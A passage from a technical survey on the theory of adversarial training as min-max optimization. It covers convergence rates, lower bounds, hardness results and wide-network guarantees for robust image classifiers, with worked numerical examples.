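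4. The envelope's gradient has length 2ℓd, so each step lowers the envelope by at least (η/2)‖∇Φ_λ(θₜ)‖² − 2ℓηδ − ℓη²‖g‖². Adding these inequalities over T steps gives the bound.

With the best constant step size, the first two terms add up to 4√(ℓΔ(G² + σ²)/T), so about 16ℓΔ(G² + σ²)/τ⁴ steps bring their sum down to τ². The number of steps grows as 1/τ⁴, as it does for ordinary SGD, and this result doesn't assume concavity. With ℓ = 10, Δ = 2.3, σ = 1, G = 3 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 36.8 million steps.

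Large minibatches help much less than they do for a smooth loss. Removing all the noise reduces the number of steps only from 36.8 million to 33.1 million, because the G² term remains. The gradient stays large near a kink, so only a smaller step size keeps the weights from overshooting.

The floor, 4ℓδ, does not depend on μ, whereas the floor of Wang and colleagues, 2L_θx²δ/μ, grows without limit as the attack problem flattens (μ → 0). The proof here compares only loss values, not distances from the maximizer, so it holds when the attacked input is far from the maximizer, and even when the gradient points the wrong way.

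Such an attack can still keep training away from the minimum. In the earlier example with losses 1 + θ and 0.8 − θ, the robust loss is lowest at θ = −0.1, where it is 0.9. An attack with δ = 0.2 may return the second loss whenever θ is between −0.1 and 0, and each descent step then increases θ. Above 0 the gap between the losses exceeds 0.2, so the attack must return the first loss, and θ decreases again. Training can therefore stay near θ = 0, where the robust loss is 1.

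The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the attack comes close to the global maximum, on average over images and steps. A small FOSC does not guarantee this when the attack problem is not concave. For neural networks, finding a perturbation that close to the maximum can be intractable.

### A linear classifier with an exact attack

Logistic regression avoids this difficulty. Its loss log(1 + exp(−yθ·x')) increases with −yθ·x', which is linear in the perturbed input. Each pixel can therefore move independently to the edge of its range that increases the loss, and the worst input is x − εy sign(θ). A single sign step of size ε finds it exactly, and the worst-case loss is

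log(1 + exp(−yθ·x + ε‖θ‖₁))

The exponent is convex in the weights θ, and log(1 + exp(·)) is convex and increasing, so the robust loss is also convex in θ. Strong concavity does not hold here, but training requires only the maximizer.

Because of convexity, stochastic subgradient descent, which follows the gradient at the worst input, approaches the minimum itself and not just a stationary point. Let θ* be a minimizer, R its distance from the starting weights, and G a bound on the length of every example's subgradient. Then

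E‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ E‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η E[Φ(θₜ) − Φ(θ*)] + η²G²

Adding these inequalities and choosing η = R/(G√T) shows that the weights averaged over the run have an expected robust loss at most RG/√T above the minimum. Averaging the weights is valid here because the loss is convex, but it is not valid in the nonconvex theorems. The proof needs no separate variance bound because G already limits the noise.

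For CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8/255, no coordinate of the subgradient exceeds 1 + ε, so G is at most about 57. With R = 1, the bound guarantees a loss within 0.01 of the minimum after about 33 million steps. If some classifier labels every attacked training image correctly, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the loss, so no minimizer exists. The bound still holds relative to the loss at any fixed weights at distance R.

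The minimum often lies on a kink. Let sᵢ be the probability of the wrong class for example i under attack. The weight of pixel j is zero at a minimum if the absolute value of the average of sᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ is at most ε times the average of sᵢ. The classifier therefore gives no weight to pixels that are weakly related to the label, and the slope in those coordinates can still jump no matter how long training continues.

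### Concave attack problems

If the loss is concave in the perturbed input but not strongly concave, every local maximum is global, so an attack can get within any δ > 0 of the maximum loss. Starting at distance D from a maximizer, gradient ascent with step size 1/L_xx takes at most L_xxD²/(2δ) steps. In the numerical example, a floor of 0.01 requires δ = 0.00025. With L_xx = 10 and D = 1.74, the attack takes about 60,000 steps, or about 490 with Nesterov's accelerated method, compared with 96 in the strongly concave example with μ = 1.

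The required δ is order τ², so plain ascent takes order τ⁻² steps per attack and order τ⁻⁶ gradients over the whole run. Acceleration reduces the total to order τ⁻⁵. If the input gradients are noisy, each attack takes order τ⁻⁴ steps, which gives the total of τ⁻⁸ that Lin and colleagues list for this approach.

SGDA also has a rate of τ⁻⁸. The usual tracking argument fails, because the set of maximizers can change abruptly when the weights barely move. But the maximum value changes slowly, by at most about η_θG² per step. Lin and colleagues therefore divide the run into blocks of B steps and compare the perturbation with a maximizer for the weights at the start of each block. With exact gradients, and with D now the diameter of the allowed region, the average loss gap is at most

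η_θ(B + 1)G² + ℓD²/(2B)

plus a term for the initial gap. The first part comes from the movement of the weights during the block, and the second from the remaining ascent error. The best block length makes the sum of order GD√(ℓη_θ). Reducing this to order τ²/ℓ requires a weight step of order τ⁴, and the method then needs order τ⁻⁶ iterations. With noise, the ascent step must shrink to order τ² and the weight step to order τ⁶, which gives τ⁻⁸.

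The 2020 theorem gave a weight step of order τ⁴ for the noisy case. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) corrects this and simplifies the proof. With ℓ = 10, G = 3, σ = 1, τ = 0.1 and the allowed region of one CIFAR-10 image, the corrected weight step is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding an update this small to an ordinary weight would not change it.

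Rafique and colleagues reduce the noisy rate to τ⁻⁶, up to logarithms, by approximately computing the point ŵ of the envelope. In each round they add a quadratic centred at the current weights, which makes the problem convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation. They then take stochastic subgradient steps on both variables and move the centre to the resulting weights. About τ⁻² rounds are enough, each with up to order τ⁻⁴ steps. Their main theorem allows f itself to have kinks, provided that f is weakly convex in the weights. Only a faster special case requires the loss to be linear in the perturbation, although Lin and colleagues describe the τ⁻⁶ result as limited to such losses.

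Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods*, restore strong concavity by subtracting a quadratic with a coefficient of order τ from the attack objective. With exact gradients and accelerated ascent, they need order τ⁻³·⁵ gradients to find a pair (θ, x') at which changing either variable alone yields little first-order improvement. Turning such a pair into a τ-stationary point of the envelope requires a pair tolerance of order τ², which raises the number of gradients to order τ⁻⁷.

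In *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, Wu, Gu and Yang (September 2026) settled how far such rates can improve. They proved that gradient methods need at least order ℓ²DΔ/τ³ gradients without noise and order ℓ³D²Δ/τ⁶ when the noise has bounded variance. The bounds cover methods that change a coordinate only after some gradient has been nonzero there, as SGDA does on the hard problem used in the proof. More complicated methods with nested loops already achieve both rates, up to a logarithmic factor in the noise-free case.

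| Method for concave attack problems | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent with an inner attack | τ⁻⁶ | τ⁻⁸ | Jin and colleagues |
| SGDA | τ⁻⁶ | τ⁻⁸ | Lin and colleagues |
| Proximally guided subgradient method | τ⁻⁶ | τ⁻⁶ | Rafique and colleagues |
| Ascent with an added quadratic | τ⁻⁷ | No result | Nouiehed and colleagues |
| Lower bound | τ⁻³ | τ⁻⁶ | Wu and colleagues |

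The noise-free bound comes from subtracting a quadratic with μ of order τ²/(ℓD²). This changes the robust loss by only about τ²/ℓ and makes κ of order ℓ²D²/τ². The best noise-free methods for strongly concave problems take about √κ·ℓΔ/τ² gradients, which is ℓ²DΔ/τ³ for this κ. To prove that no method is faster, Wu and colleagues build a chain in which a method can uncover the next weight coordinate only after information has passed through a whole block of perturbation coordinates.

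The τ⁻⁶ bound for the noisy case comes from adding randomness only to the gradient with respect to the perturbation. In adversarial training that gradient is exact for a given image, so the τ⁻⁵ total for SGD with accelerated inner attacks is consistent with the bound.

### A finite set of candidate attacks

Standard losses are not concave in the image, but one can make the attack problem concave by replacing the ball with a finite list of attacks. If f₁, …, f_M are the losses under M attacks, then

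max over j of fⱼ(θ) = max over p of Σ pⱼfⱼ(θ)

where p ranges over nonnegative weights that sum to one. The right-hand side is linear in p, and therefore concave. In the earlier two-weight example, p = (0.7, 0.3) gives the mixture that yields a descent direction.

Plain descent-ascent can oscillate on such a problem, but Zhang and colleagues proved that Smoothed-AGDA's moving anchor stabilizes it. Without noise, their method needs on the order of τ⁻⁴ iterations for general concave problems, and τ⁻² for a maximum over finitely many losses if the tied losses satisfy an extra condition. Both rates apply to pairs, not to the envelope.

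Nouiehed and colleagues tested their added quadratic on a true finite maximum, the largest of the average losses for three kinds of clothing in Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary training with minibatches correctly classified 683 of 1,000 test images in the worst category. Minimizing the maximum raised this to 712, and adding the quadratic raised it to 734, averaged over 50 runs. With full gradients the quadratic made little difference (756 against 750), so it seems to help mainly when the gradients are noisy. However, their theorem covers only exact gradients.

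For adversarial training, they attack each image ten times, pushing the network towards a different label each time, and minimize the largest of the ten losses. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, their network classified 94.22% of test images correctly under a 40-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues' method scored 78.67%, but it was trained at a radius of only 0.35. A competing method trained at 0.4 reached 94.11%, so the benefit of the finite maximum itself appears small.

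The theorem does not fully apply to this training either, because it assumes M fixed loss functions and the attacked images change with the weights. Danskin's theorem allows one to ignore this change when the images maximize the training loss. A targeted attack instead maximizes the network's preference for a chosen label, so changes in the images it produces can have a first-order effect on the training loss. The largest of the ten losses is also only a lower bound on the robust loss, and Nouiehed and colleagues do not bound the difference.

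### ReLU networks and downward kinks

Weak convexity rules out downward kinks in f as a function of the weights, but ReLU networks can produce them. One example is a network with a single weight a that gives the correct class a score of max(0, ax'), with loss log(1 + exp(−max(0, ax'))), clean input 1 and ε = 0.5. For positive a, the worst input is 0.5, and the slope of the robust loss just above a = 0 is −0.25. For negative a, the loss is constant at ln 2. The slope therefore drops from 0 to −0.25 as a increases through zero, so the kink remains even after taking the worst case over the perturbation, and no added quadratic can make the function convex.

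Lin and colleagues (2024) extend SGDA to losses that are not smooth in either variable. They prove rates of τ⁻⁶ for strongly concave attack problems, up to logarithmic factors, and τ⁻⁸ for concave ones, with or without noise. Strong concavity no longer makes Φ smooth, because kinks in f can carry over to Φ. They mention ReLU networks as a motivation, but their theorems assume weak convexity in the weights, which the one-weight network violates.

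*On the Convergence of Proximal Algorithms for Weakly-convex Min-max Optimization*, by Tapia-Riera, Castera and Papadakis (2026), assumes smooth gradients and strong concavity, which rule out kinks in the robust loss. Under these assumptions, it proves a noise-free rate of τ⁻² for methods that alternate between the two variables, and it widens the range of permitted step sizes.

Shi and Luo (2026) drop the weak convexity assumption in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. They replace the Moreau envelope with Goldstein stationarity, which holds at a point if the convex hull of the gradients at all weights within a radius r contains a vector of length at most τ. For |θ|, every point within r of zero meets this condition, because its neighbourhood contains slopes of both −1 and 1. Danskin's Descent Direction uses the same shortest-vector idea, but applies it to tied perturbations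 instead of nearby weights.

Their methods allow noise and use only loss values. They average the loss over a small ball of weights and perturbations, which makes it smooth, and estimate the gradient of this average from the loss at random points. For a concave attack problem, the method that finds a stationary point of Φ needs on the order of

d_θ^(11/2) d_x / (r⁵τ⁸)

loss evaluations, where d_θ and d_x are the numbers of weights and input values. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the first factor alone is about 5 × 10³⁸. Shi and Luo also still assume that the loss is concave in the perturbed input, which excludes the standard attack on a ReLU classifier.

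## When the attack problem is not concave

SGD converges even when the attack problem is not concave, provided every attack achieves a loss within δ of the maximum in the allowed region. The remaining difficulty is finding such attacks. If no efficient attack can guarantee a small δ, one can accept a weaker kind of solution or train against a different objective.

### How hard the attack can be

Sinha and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can have weights for which finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem, because it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof uses a result of Guy Katz and colleagues about 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three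 variables or their negations with "or". Katz and colleagues showed that one could solve 3-SAT by deciding whether a ReLU network's output reaches a given threshold somewhere in a box, which an attack that finds the maximum output would do.

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show how this works. Represent variable i by an input aᵢ between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For clause j, let sⱼ be the sum of its three terms, where a negated variable contributes 1 − aᵢ. Let d be the largest number of clauses that share a variable, and let the network compute

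z = (d/2) Σᵢ (|2aᵢ − 1| − 1) − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ)

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value. The first sum is zero only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second is zero only if every clause holds, so z reaches 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. Moving an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 never lowers z, because the first sum gains d per unit of movement and the second loses at most d. The maximum is therefore at a corner of the box. If the formula has no solution, at least one clause fails there, so z is at most −1.

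With the loss log(1 + eᶻ), the worst-case loss is 0.69 if a solution exists and at most 0.31 otherwise. An attack guaranteed to come within δ = 0.3 of the worst case would therefore solve 3-SAT, so even this crude approximation is NP-hard. The problem stays hard at a small radius, because multiplying the slopes of the first layer by about 16 shrinks the box to ε = 8/255.

These weights encode a logic puzzle, and nothing in the lemma implies that training produces similar weights. NP-hardness also describes how computation grows across a family of networks, so it doesn't tell us how much computation is needed to attack one trained classifier on one image. If no ReLU switches on or off inside the box, the difference between any two logits is linear there, and one sign step of size ε maximizes it. If k units can switch, there are at most 2ᵏ on-off patterns, and each gives a linear program. An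 exact attack on a trained network is therefore easy if few units can switch near the image, but may or may not be easy if thousands can.

Maximizing a smooth nonconcave function is also NP-hard in the worst case, so smooth activations alone do not remove the difficulty. Adding a large enough distance penalty, as in Sinha and colleagues' method, removes it.

### Stationary pairs

A less ambitious goal is a pair (θ, x') at which neither the weights nor the perturbed input can improve much to first order. For a tolerance τ, this means that

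⟨∇_θ f(θ, x'), θ − w⟩ ≤ τ for all allowed weights w, and

⟨∇ₓ f(θ, x'), v − x'⟩ ≤ τ for all allowed inputs v.

The second condition is that FOSC, the attack criterion of Wang and colleagues, is at most τ. When τ = 0, the pairs that satisfy both conditions are exactly those that a step of projected gradient descent-ascent leaves unchanged.

A stationary pair need not describe a robust model. An example is f(θ, u) = θu + u², with u between −1 and 1 and no limit on θ. The robust loss is 1 + |θ|, and at its minimum, θ = 0, the worst perturbations are 1 and −1. But the only exact stationary pair is θ = 0 and u = 0, where the perturbation does the least damage possible. Stationarity is therefore a weak requirement, and the hardness results show that even finding a stationary pair can be intractable.

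The results use three classes of search problems, all of which are guaranteed to have a solution:

- PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding another end of a path in an exponentially large graph of paths and cycles, given one end.
- PLS contains the problems that reduce to finding a local optimum by steps that each improve a score.
- CLS contains the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS, and finding a fixed point of gradient descent is among its hardest members.

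Descent-ascent can cycle because it has no natural measure of progress like the loss in gradient descent, which falls at every small enough step.

### From coupled to product constraints

Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that approximate stationary pairs always exist on bounded convex regions, but that finding one is PPAD-hard under coupled constraints, where the choices available to one side depend on what the other has chosen. They also proved that any algorithm that can only query the values and gradients of f needs a number of queries exponential in 1/τ or in the dimension d.

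In adversarial training, the allowed perturbations do not depend on the weights. Theorists call this a product constraint, and the 2021 theorem does not cover it. The 2021 query bound holds even for losses that are concave in the perturbation, but under product constraints polynomially many queries suffice for such losses. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) strengthens the 2021 result for coupled constraints to constant accuracy, again for losses that are concave in the maximizing variable.

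The coupled proofs use a loss of the form ⟨F(u), u − v⟩, where one side chooses u, the other chooses v, and the constraints force u and v to be nearly equal. The gradients in u and v are then close to F(u) and −F(u), respectively, and a stationary pair solves a hard problem about F. The argument fails without the constraints, because if one side gains by matching the other's choice, the other side gains by moving away.

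Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, got around this obstacle by building a new loss. At any stationary pair of this loss, either the pair solves a problem about a logic circuit, or u and v are nearly equal somewhere and the pair solves a problem about F. Both problems are PPAD-hard, so finding a stationary pair is PPAD-hard even when each side can choose freely from the cube [0, 1]ᵈ.

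This result assumes that PPAD contains problems with no polynomial-time algorithm. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the assumption for algorithms that query f and its gradient. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in d, even if τ shrinks only polynomially as d grows and computation between queries is unlimited. By contrast, when there is no inner maximum, finding a stationary point of a smooth function takes order τ⁻² exact gradients in any dimension.

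Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness even for quadratic polynomials that have no squared terms and contain each variable in at most three terms. Such a polynomial is linear in each variable separately, but a product u₁u₂ of two perturbation variables curves upward when both increase together, so the loss is not concave.

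Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) showed in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is hard even with one variable per side. Finding a τ-approximate fixed point of descent-ascent on the unit square is CLS-hard, and a deterministic algorithm needs at least order 1/√τ queries. These bounds rule out only very fast algorithms. At τ = 10⁻⁸ the query bound is of order 10,000, and a grid search always works with order τ⁻² queries.

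| Source | Constraints | Variables per side | Accuracy | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved Hardness Results* | Coupled | Growing | Constant | Descent-ascent fixed point | PPAD-hard |
| Bernasconi and Castiglioni | Product | Growing | Inverse polynomial | Stationary pair | PPAD-hard |
| Bernasconi and colleagues (queries) | Product | Growing | Inverse polynomial in d | Stationary pair | Exponentially many queries |
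| Bernasconi and colleagues (quadratics) | Product | Growing | Inverse polynomial | Stationary pair | PPAD-hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Product | One | May be exponentially small | Descent-ascent fixed point | CLS-hard, order 1/√τ queries |

All of these are worst-case theorems about smooth losses on bounded regions. Their hard losses are built from circuits and polynomials rather than classifiers and images, and none of the theorems uses the structure of Φ, in which each training image has its own perturbation. Under the maximum norm, FOSC is at most 2ε‖∇ₓf‖₁. If this bound is below τ, every perturbation meets the second condition, and one can leave the images unaltered and minimize over the weights alone. Hardness at a given τ therefore requires ε to be large enough for the bound to reach τ.

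The query bound also does not contradict the theorem that a polynomial number of weight updates is enough for SGD with a near-global attack. That theorem counts each attack as one operation, however many queries the attack needs.

### Alternating best responses

Some training schemes can fail to converge even when the attack problem is concave. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues (2023) studied adversarial training as a game in which the classifier and the attacker take turns playing their best response to each other. They proved that this process may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique Nash equilibrium and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

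A simplified game with two features shows what can go wrong. The product of feature and label (±1) averages 1 for the strong feature and 0.1 for the weak one. The attacker can shift each average by up to 0.3. For each feature, the classifier picks the weight w that minimizes w²/2 − w × (shifted average), so its best response is to set w equal to the shifted average.

Training on clean data gives the two features weights of 1 and 0.1. The attacker lowers both features' averages by 0.3, to 0.7 and −0.2, and retraining sets the weights to these values. Since the weak feature's weight is now negative, the attacker raises that feature's average to 0.4. Retraining changes its weight to 0.4, the attacker lowers the average to −0.2 again, and the weight alternates between −0.2 and 0.4 forever.

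At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the weak feature's average to zero and the classifier ignores that feature. The classifier's weights, 0.7 and 0, give an average score of 0.49 for the correct label under the worst attack, compared with 0.41 for each classifier in the cycle.

The loss in this example is convex in the weights and linear in the attacker's shifts, so the cycle comes from retraining fully after each attack. SGD with an inner attack would move the weak weight only a little at each step, and the weight would stay near zero. When the attack problem is not concave, there may be no equilibrium. In the earlier example θu + u², the best perturbation is always 1 or −1. If the perturbation is fixed at 1, the loss falls without limit as θ decreases, and if it is fixed at −1, the same happens as θ increases.

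### Training against a fixed attack algorithm

Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, replace the unattainable maximum with the output of specific attacks. Suppose that the attacker has k algorithms, and let Aᵢ(θ, r) be the perturbed input that algorithm i finds at weights θ with random seed r. The new objective is

g(θ) = E[ maxᵢ f(θ, Aᵢ(θ, rᵢ)) ]

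where the expectation is over the seeds. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw new seeds, which fix each attack's starting point and other random choices.
2. Run all k attacks at the current weights and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.
3. Compute the total gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, including the effect of the weights on the attack's output.
4. Take a descent step along this gradient.

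After the last iteration, the method returns the weights from a random one. The total gradient in step 3 is

∇_θ f(θ, A(θ)) + DA(θ) ∇ₓ f(θ, A(θ))

where DA(θ) contains the derivatives of the attack's output. Standard training uses only the first term, which Danskin's theorem justifies when the attack finds a unique maximizer. For a weaker attack, the second term can matter a lot. Take f(θ, u) = θu − u²/2 and an attack of five ascent steps of size 0.1 from u = 0, which reaches u = 0.41θ. The first term alone is 0.41θ and the total gradient is 0.65θ, while the gradient of the true worst-case loss is θ.

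Fiez and colleagues assume that f is bounded and changes at most G times as fast as its arguments, and that its first and second derivatives vary smoothly. For a fixed seed, the attack's output must change at most G' times as fast as the weights, and its derivatives at most L' times as fast. They do not assume concavity. If L is the smoothness constant of f and B bounds its absolute value, then

16 B L̂ Ĝ² / τ⁴ steps, with L̂ = L(1 + G')² + GL' and Ĝ = G(1 + G'),

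are enough for the expected squared gradient of g's Moreau envelope to be at most τ². The proof shows that the envelope almost always decreases on average, which rules out endless cycles. If the attacks involve no randomness, a method that repeatedly minimizes g plus a quadratic penalty needs only order τ⁻³ gradients, up to logarithms.

The constants can be very large. For K steps of ordinary gradient ascent with step size η, the general bound on G' is (1 + ηL)ᴷ. Ten steps with ηL = 1 give a bound of 1,024, which multiplies the number of training steps by at least 10¹². With ηL = 0.1, the multiplier is at least 167. Fiez and colleagues argue that such growth is rare in practice. In their MNIST experiment, the length of the total gradient did not grow exponentially as they increased the attack from 20 to 100 steps. But they did not measure how fast the gradient changes, which affects L̂.

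That experiment compared total gradients with the usual ones on a convolutional network. The attack took ten ascent steps without projection, and training ran for 100 epochs. Averaged over five runs, the network trained with total gradients was the most accurate under attack. It also ranked first under attacks with other step sizes and under Adam, a different optimizer. Standard adversarial training came second, and training without attacks came last. The result supports differentiating through a weak attack, but the network used ReLU and max-pooling, which violate the theorem's smoothness assumptions. Only the number and size of the steps limited the perturbations, so the accuracies do not correspond to a fixed radius.

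They left out projection because it makes the attack nonsmooth. In their example, f(θ, u) = θu with u between 0 and 1, and the attack takes one ascent step of size η from u = 0. For θ ≥ 0, the projected step reaches u = min(1, ηθ), so the loss g(θ) is ηθ² up to θ = 1/η and θ afterwards. The slope drops from 2 to 1 at θ = 1/η, so g is not even weakly convex there.

Sign steps cause a worse problem, because g can jump when a sign in the attack changes. For example, let f(θ, u) = θu + u³ with u between −1 and 1, and let the attack take one sign step of size 1 from u = 0. Then g is θ + 1 for positive θ and −θ − 1 for negative θ, so it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. For a fixed seed, a small change in the weights usually leaves every sign unchanged, so the perturbation does not move. The second term of the total gradient is then zero, and ordinary PGD training already follows the gradient of g almost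 everywhere.

The true robust loss is lowest at θ = −0.75, where it is 0.25. If training starts there, the attack returns u = −1 and each descent step increases θ. Eventually θ hovers around zero, where the robust loss is about 1, even though g is close to its lowest value when θ is just below zero. Training has found a weight that defeats this attack but does not resist the worst perturbation. Since g is never larger than Φ, the theorem of Fiez and colleagues permits the same outcome for smooth attacks.

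### The smoothing-majorant method

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, keep the true maximum as the target and approximate it by sampling perturbations. Checking only the loss at each sample u would ignore a higher loss nearby. They therefore use

q(θ, u) = f(θ, u) + max over v of { ⟨∇ᵤ f(θ, u), v − u⟩ − (M/2)‖v − u‖² }

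where v ranges over the allowed region and M is larger than the smoothness constant L of f. The best v is one projected gradient step from u, and the added term is an increase in loss that smoothness guarantees for that step. So q lies between the loss at u and the true maximum. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a large set of random perturbations and begin with a few of them.
2. Compute q for each of the N perturbations in use, and combine the values into μ log Σ exp(q/μ), a smooth function that exceeds their maximum by at most μ log N.
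3. Take projected gradient steps on the weights until this function is nearly stationary.
4. Add more of the perturbations, reduce μ and the tolerance, and continue from the current weights.

Let β be the coverage radius, the largest distance from any allowed perturbation to the nearest sample. The maximum of q over the samples is within Mβ² of the true robust loss for all weights, because some sample is within β of the worst perturbation and the tangent plane there is accurate to second order. Using the loss itself instead of q guarantees only an error of order β. In a test with two perturbation variables, the error in the optimal value shrank as β^2.01 with q and β^1.24 without it.

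The theorem assumes bounded convex regions for both variables and a twice differentiable loss whose gradients and mixed second derivatives vary smoothly. It does not require concavity. The method returns weights that are nearly stationary for the sampled problem, meaning that some mixture of the gradients of nearly maximal q values is close to zero, apart from any component blocked by the constraints on the weights. With μ of order τ/log N, each stage takes at most order τ⁻³ log N gradient steps. If the samples eventually cover the whole region and τ goes to zero, then with probability one every limit point is stationary for the true robust loss. Bounding the distance to such points for a finite N also requires a PŁ condition.

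Covering the region is practical only in low dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, a grid with two values per coordinate has 2³⁰⁷² points and a coverage radius of 0.87. With M = 10, the error bound is 7.6, more than three times the loss of a classifier that guesses uniformly. The method also uses one perturbation for all training examples and computes the weight gradient on the full training set, so its randomness comes from the sampled perturbations, not minibatches.

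Luo and colleagues tested robust logistic regression on two medical datasets, one of 569 tumour measurements and one of 195 voice recordings from a Parkinson's study. The attacker rescaled five groups of features by up to 15%, 25% or 35%. Compared with plain sampling, using q reduced the worst-case test loss by 0.4% to 17.2% on the tumour data and by 16.3% to 31.3% on the voice data. The gains were largest with 16 samples and the widest rescaling range. On the tumour data with 35% rescaling and 1,024 samples, the worst-case loss was 0.43, against 1.98 for ordinary training.

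This attack problem is easy to solve exactly, though. The logistic loss is convex in the five scaling factors, so the worst case is at one of the 32 corners of their range, and checking all 32 takes less computation than using 1,024 random samples. The experiment confirms that q improves on plain sampling, but it doesn't show that the method is needed for this problem.

### What applies to a standard PGD-trained network

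Of these guarantees, only the one for SGD with a near-global attack allows projection and sign steps, because it depends only on the loss the attack reaches. It applies to ordinary minibatch training if the network has smooth activations and no batch normalization. Its floor is 4ℓδ, where δ is the average loss gap.

Restarting the attack gives a lower bound on δ. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST test, restarts exposed errors on another 2.8% of the images. If the restarts raised the loss by just 0.1 on those images, and the attacks used in training fell short by the same amount, δ would be at least 0.0028. With ℓ = 10, the floor would be 0.11, or a gradient norm of about 0.33, however long training continues.

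The standard network has ReLU activations and usually batch normalization, so even this guarantee does not cover it. For that network, no theorem described here bounds the number of PGD training steps needed to reach a near-stationary point of the robust loss.

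## From a stationary point to low robust error

The robust loss Φ may still be high at a stationary point, as on the flat top of Drori and Shamir's curve. Even a network with low robust loss on its training images may misclassify new images under attack. A few theorems guarantee low loss or low error, but they require strong assumptions about the network or the data, and most do not rely on stationarity.

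### Very wide networks

In ordinary training, an extremely wide network satisfies a form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in its weights near their random starting values. The gradient there is large wherever the training loss is high, so a small gradient implies a low loss. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) explain in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* why this argument fails for adversarial training. The attack's output can jump when the weights change slightly, so the loss on attacked images need not be continuous in the weights.

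They borrow an argument from online learning, the study of methods that face a new loss function at every step, possibly one that an opponent has chosen. Let fₜ(θ) be the average loss of weights θ on the images that the attack produced at step t. Let θ* be the weights with the lowest robust loss in a small convex region around the starting weights. Training takes full-batch gradient steps and projects the weights back into this region. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

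1. Projection cannot increase the distance to θ*, so ‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − θ*‖² − 2η⟨∇fₜ(θₜ), θₜ − θ*⟩ + η²‖∇fₜ(θₜ)‖².
2. Inside the region, the output of a wide network is almost linear in the weights, and the loss is convex in the output. The inner product is therefore at least fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θ*) − e, where the error e shrinks as the width grows.
3. No attack can exceed the worst case, so fₜ(θ*) ≤ Φ(θ*).
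4. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to θ*, and let G bound the length of the gradients. Adding the inequalities over T steps gives

average of fₜ(θₜ) ≤ Φ(θ*) + D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2 + e

The proof doesn't assume a good attack or a small gradient, but it bounds only the loss under the attack used in training. If that attack returned every image unchanged, the theorem would guarantee only a low clean loss. Bounding Φ itself requires adding the attack's loss gap δ, so a small bound again requires an attack that finds near-worst perturbations.

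The required width is very large. For a ReLU network with H trained layers of width m, Gao and colleagues require m to be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/ζ⁷ and at least of order d². Here ζ is the tolerance in the loss (as distinct from the gradient tolerance τ), d is the input dimension, and each layer may move a distance of R/√m. Training then takes on the order of R²H²/ζ² steps. With R = 1, H = 2 and ζ = 0.1, the first condition gives about 6.6 × 10¹¹ units per layer, ignoring constants, and doubling the depth multiplies this by 65,536.

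The region must also contain a robust network, or Φ(θ*) will be high. Gao and colleagues prove that it does for two-layer networks with smooth activations, if infinitely wide networks can represent a function near their starting weights that fits every allowed perturbation. Training without projection then brings the loss under the training attack below ζ with 99% probability, given a width of order R⁴/ζ² and about R²/ζ² steps. But the R they can guarantee may grow exponentially with the input dimension, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

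*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) removes this exponential dependence for two-layer ReLU networks, again with full-batch descent and a guarantee against only the attack used in training. The width is polynomial in d and in (n/ζ)^(1/s), where s measures how far apart the n training inputs are relative to the attack radius. This is an improvement for well-separated data, but the width grows rapidly as s shrinks. With n = 50,000, ζ = 0.1 and s = 0.1, (n/ζ)^(1/s) is about 10⁵⁷.

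Some extra capacity is unavoidable. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Gao and colleagues prove that a class that can fit any labels on n well-separated points, together with a ball around each point, has a VC dimension of at least order nd. Fitting the points alone requires only order n log n. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, nd is about 154 million and n log n is about 540,000. This comparison is for arbitrary labels, though, and real photographs have labels that follow patterns, which may make them easier to fit.

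Wide networks also help when both players are networks. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that alternating gradient descent-ascent between two-layer networks with smooth activations comes within ζ of an equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only with log(1/ζ). The result requires width of order n³ and a loss that is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, with a bilinear term connecting them. Adversarial training on images lacks this structure because the perturbation passes through the classifier's nonlinear layers.

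### Data with a margin

A strong assumption about the data can replace the assumption about width. Suppose a hyperplane through the origin separates two classes and every training input is at least a distance M from it. If M exceeds the radius ε of a Euclidean attack, this hyperplane still classifies every training input correctly after the attack.

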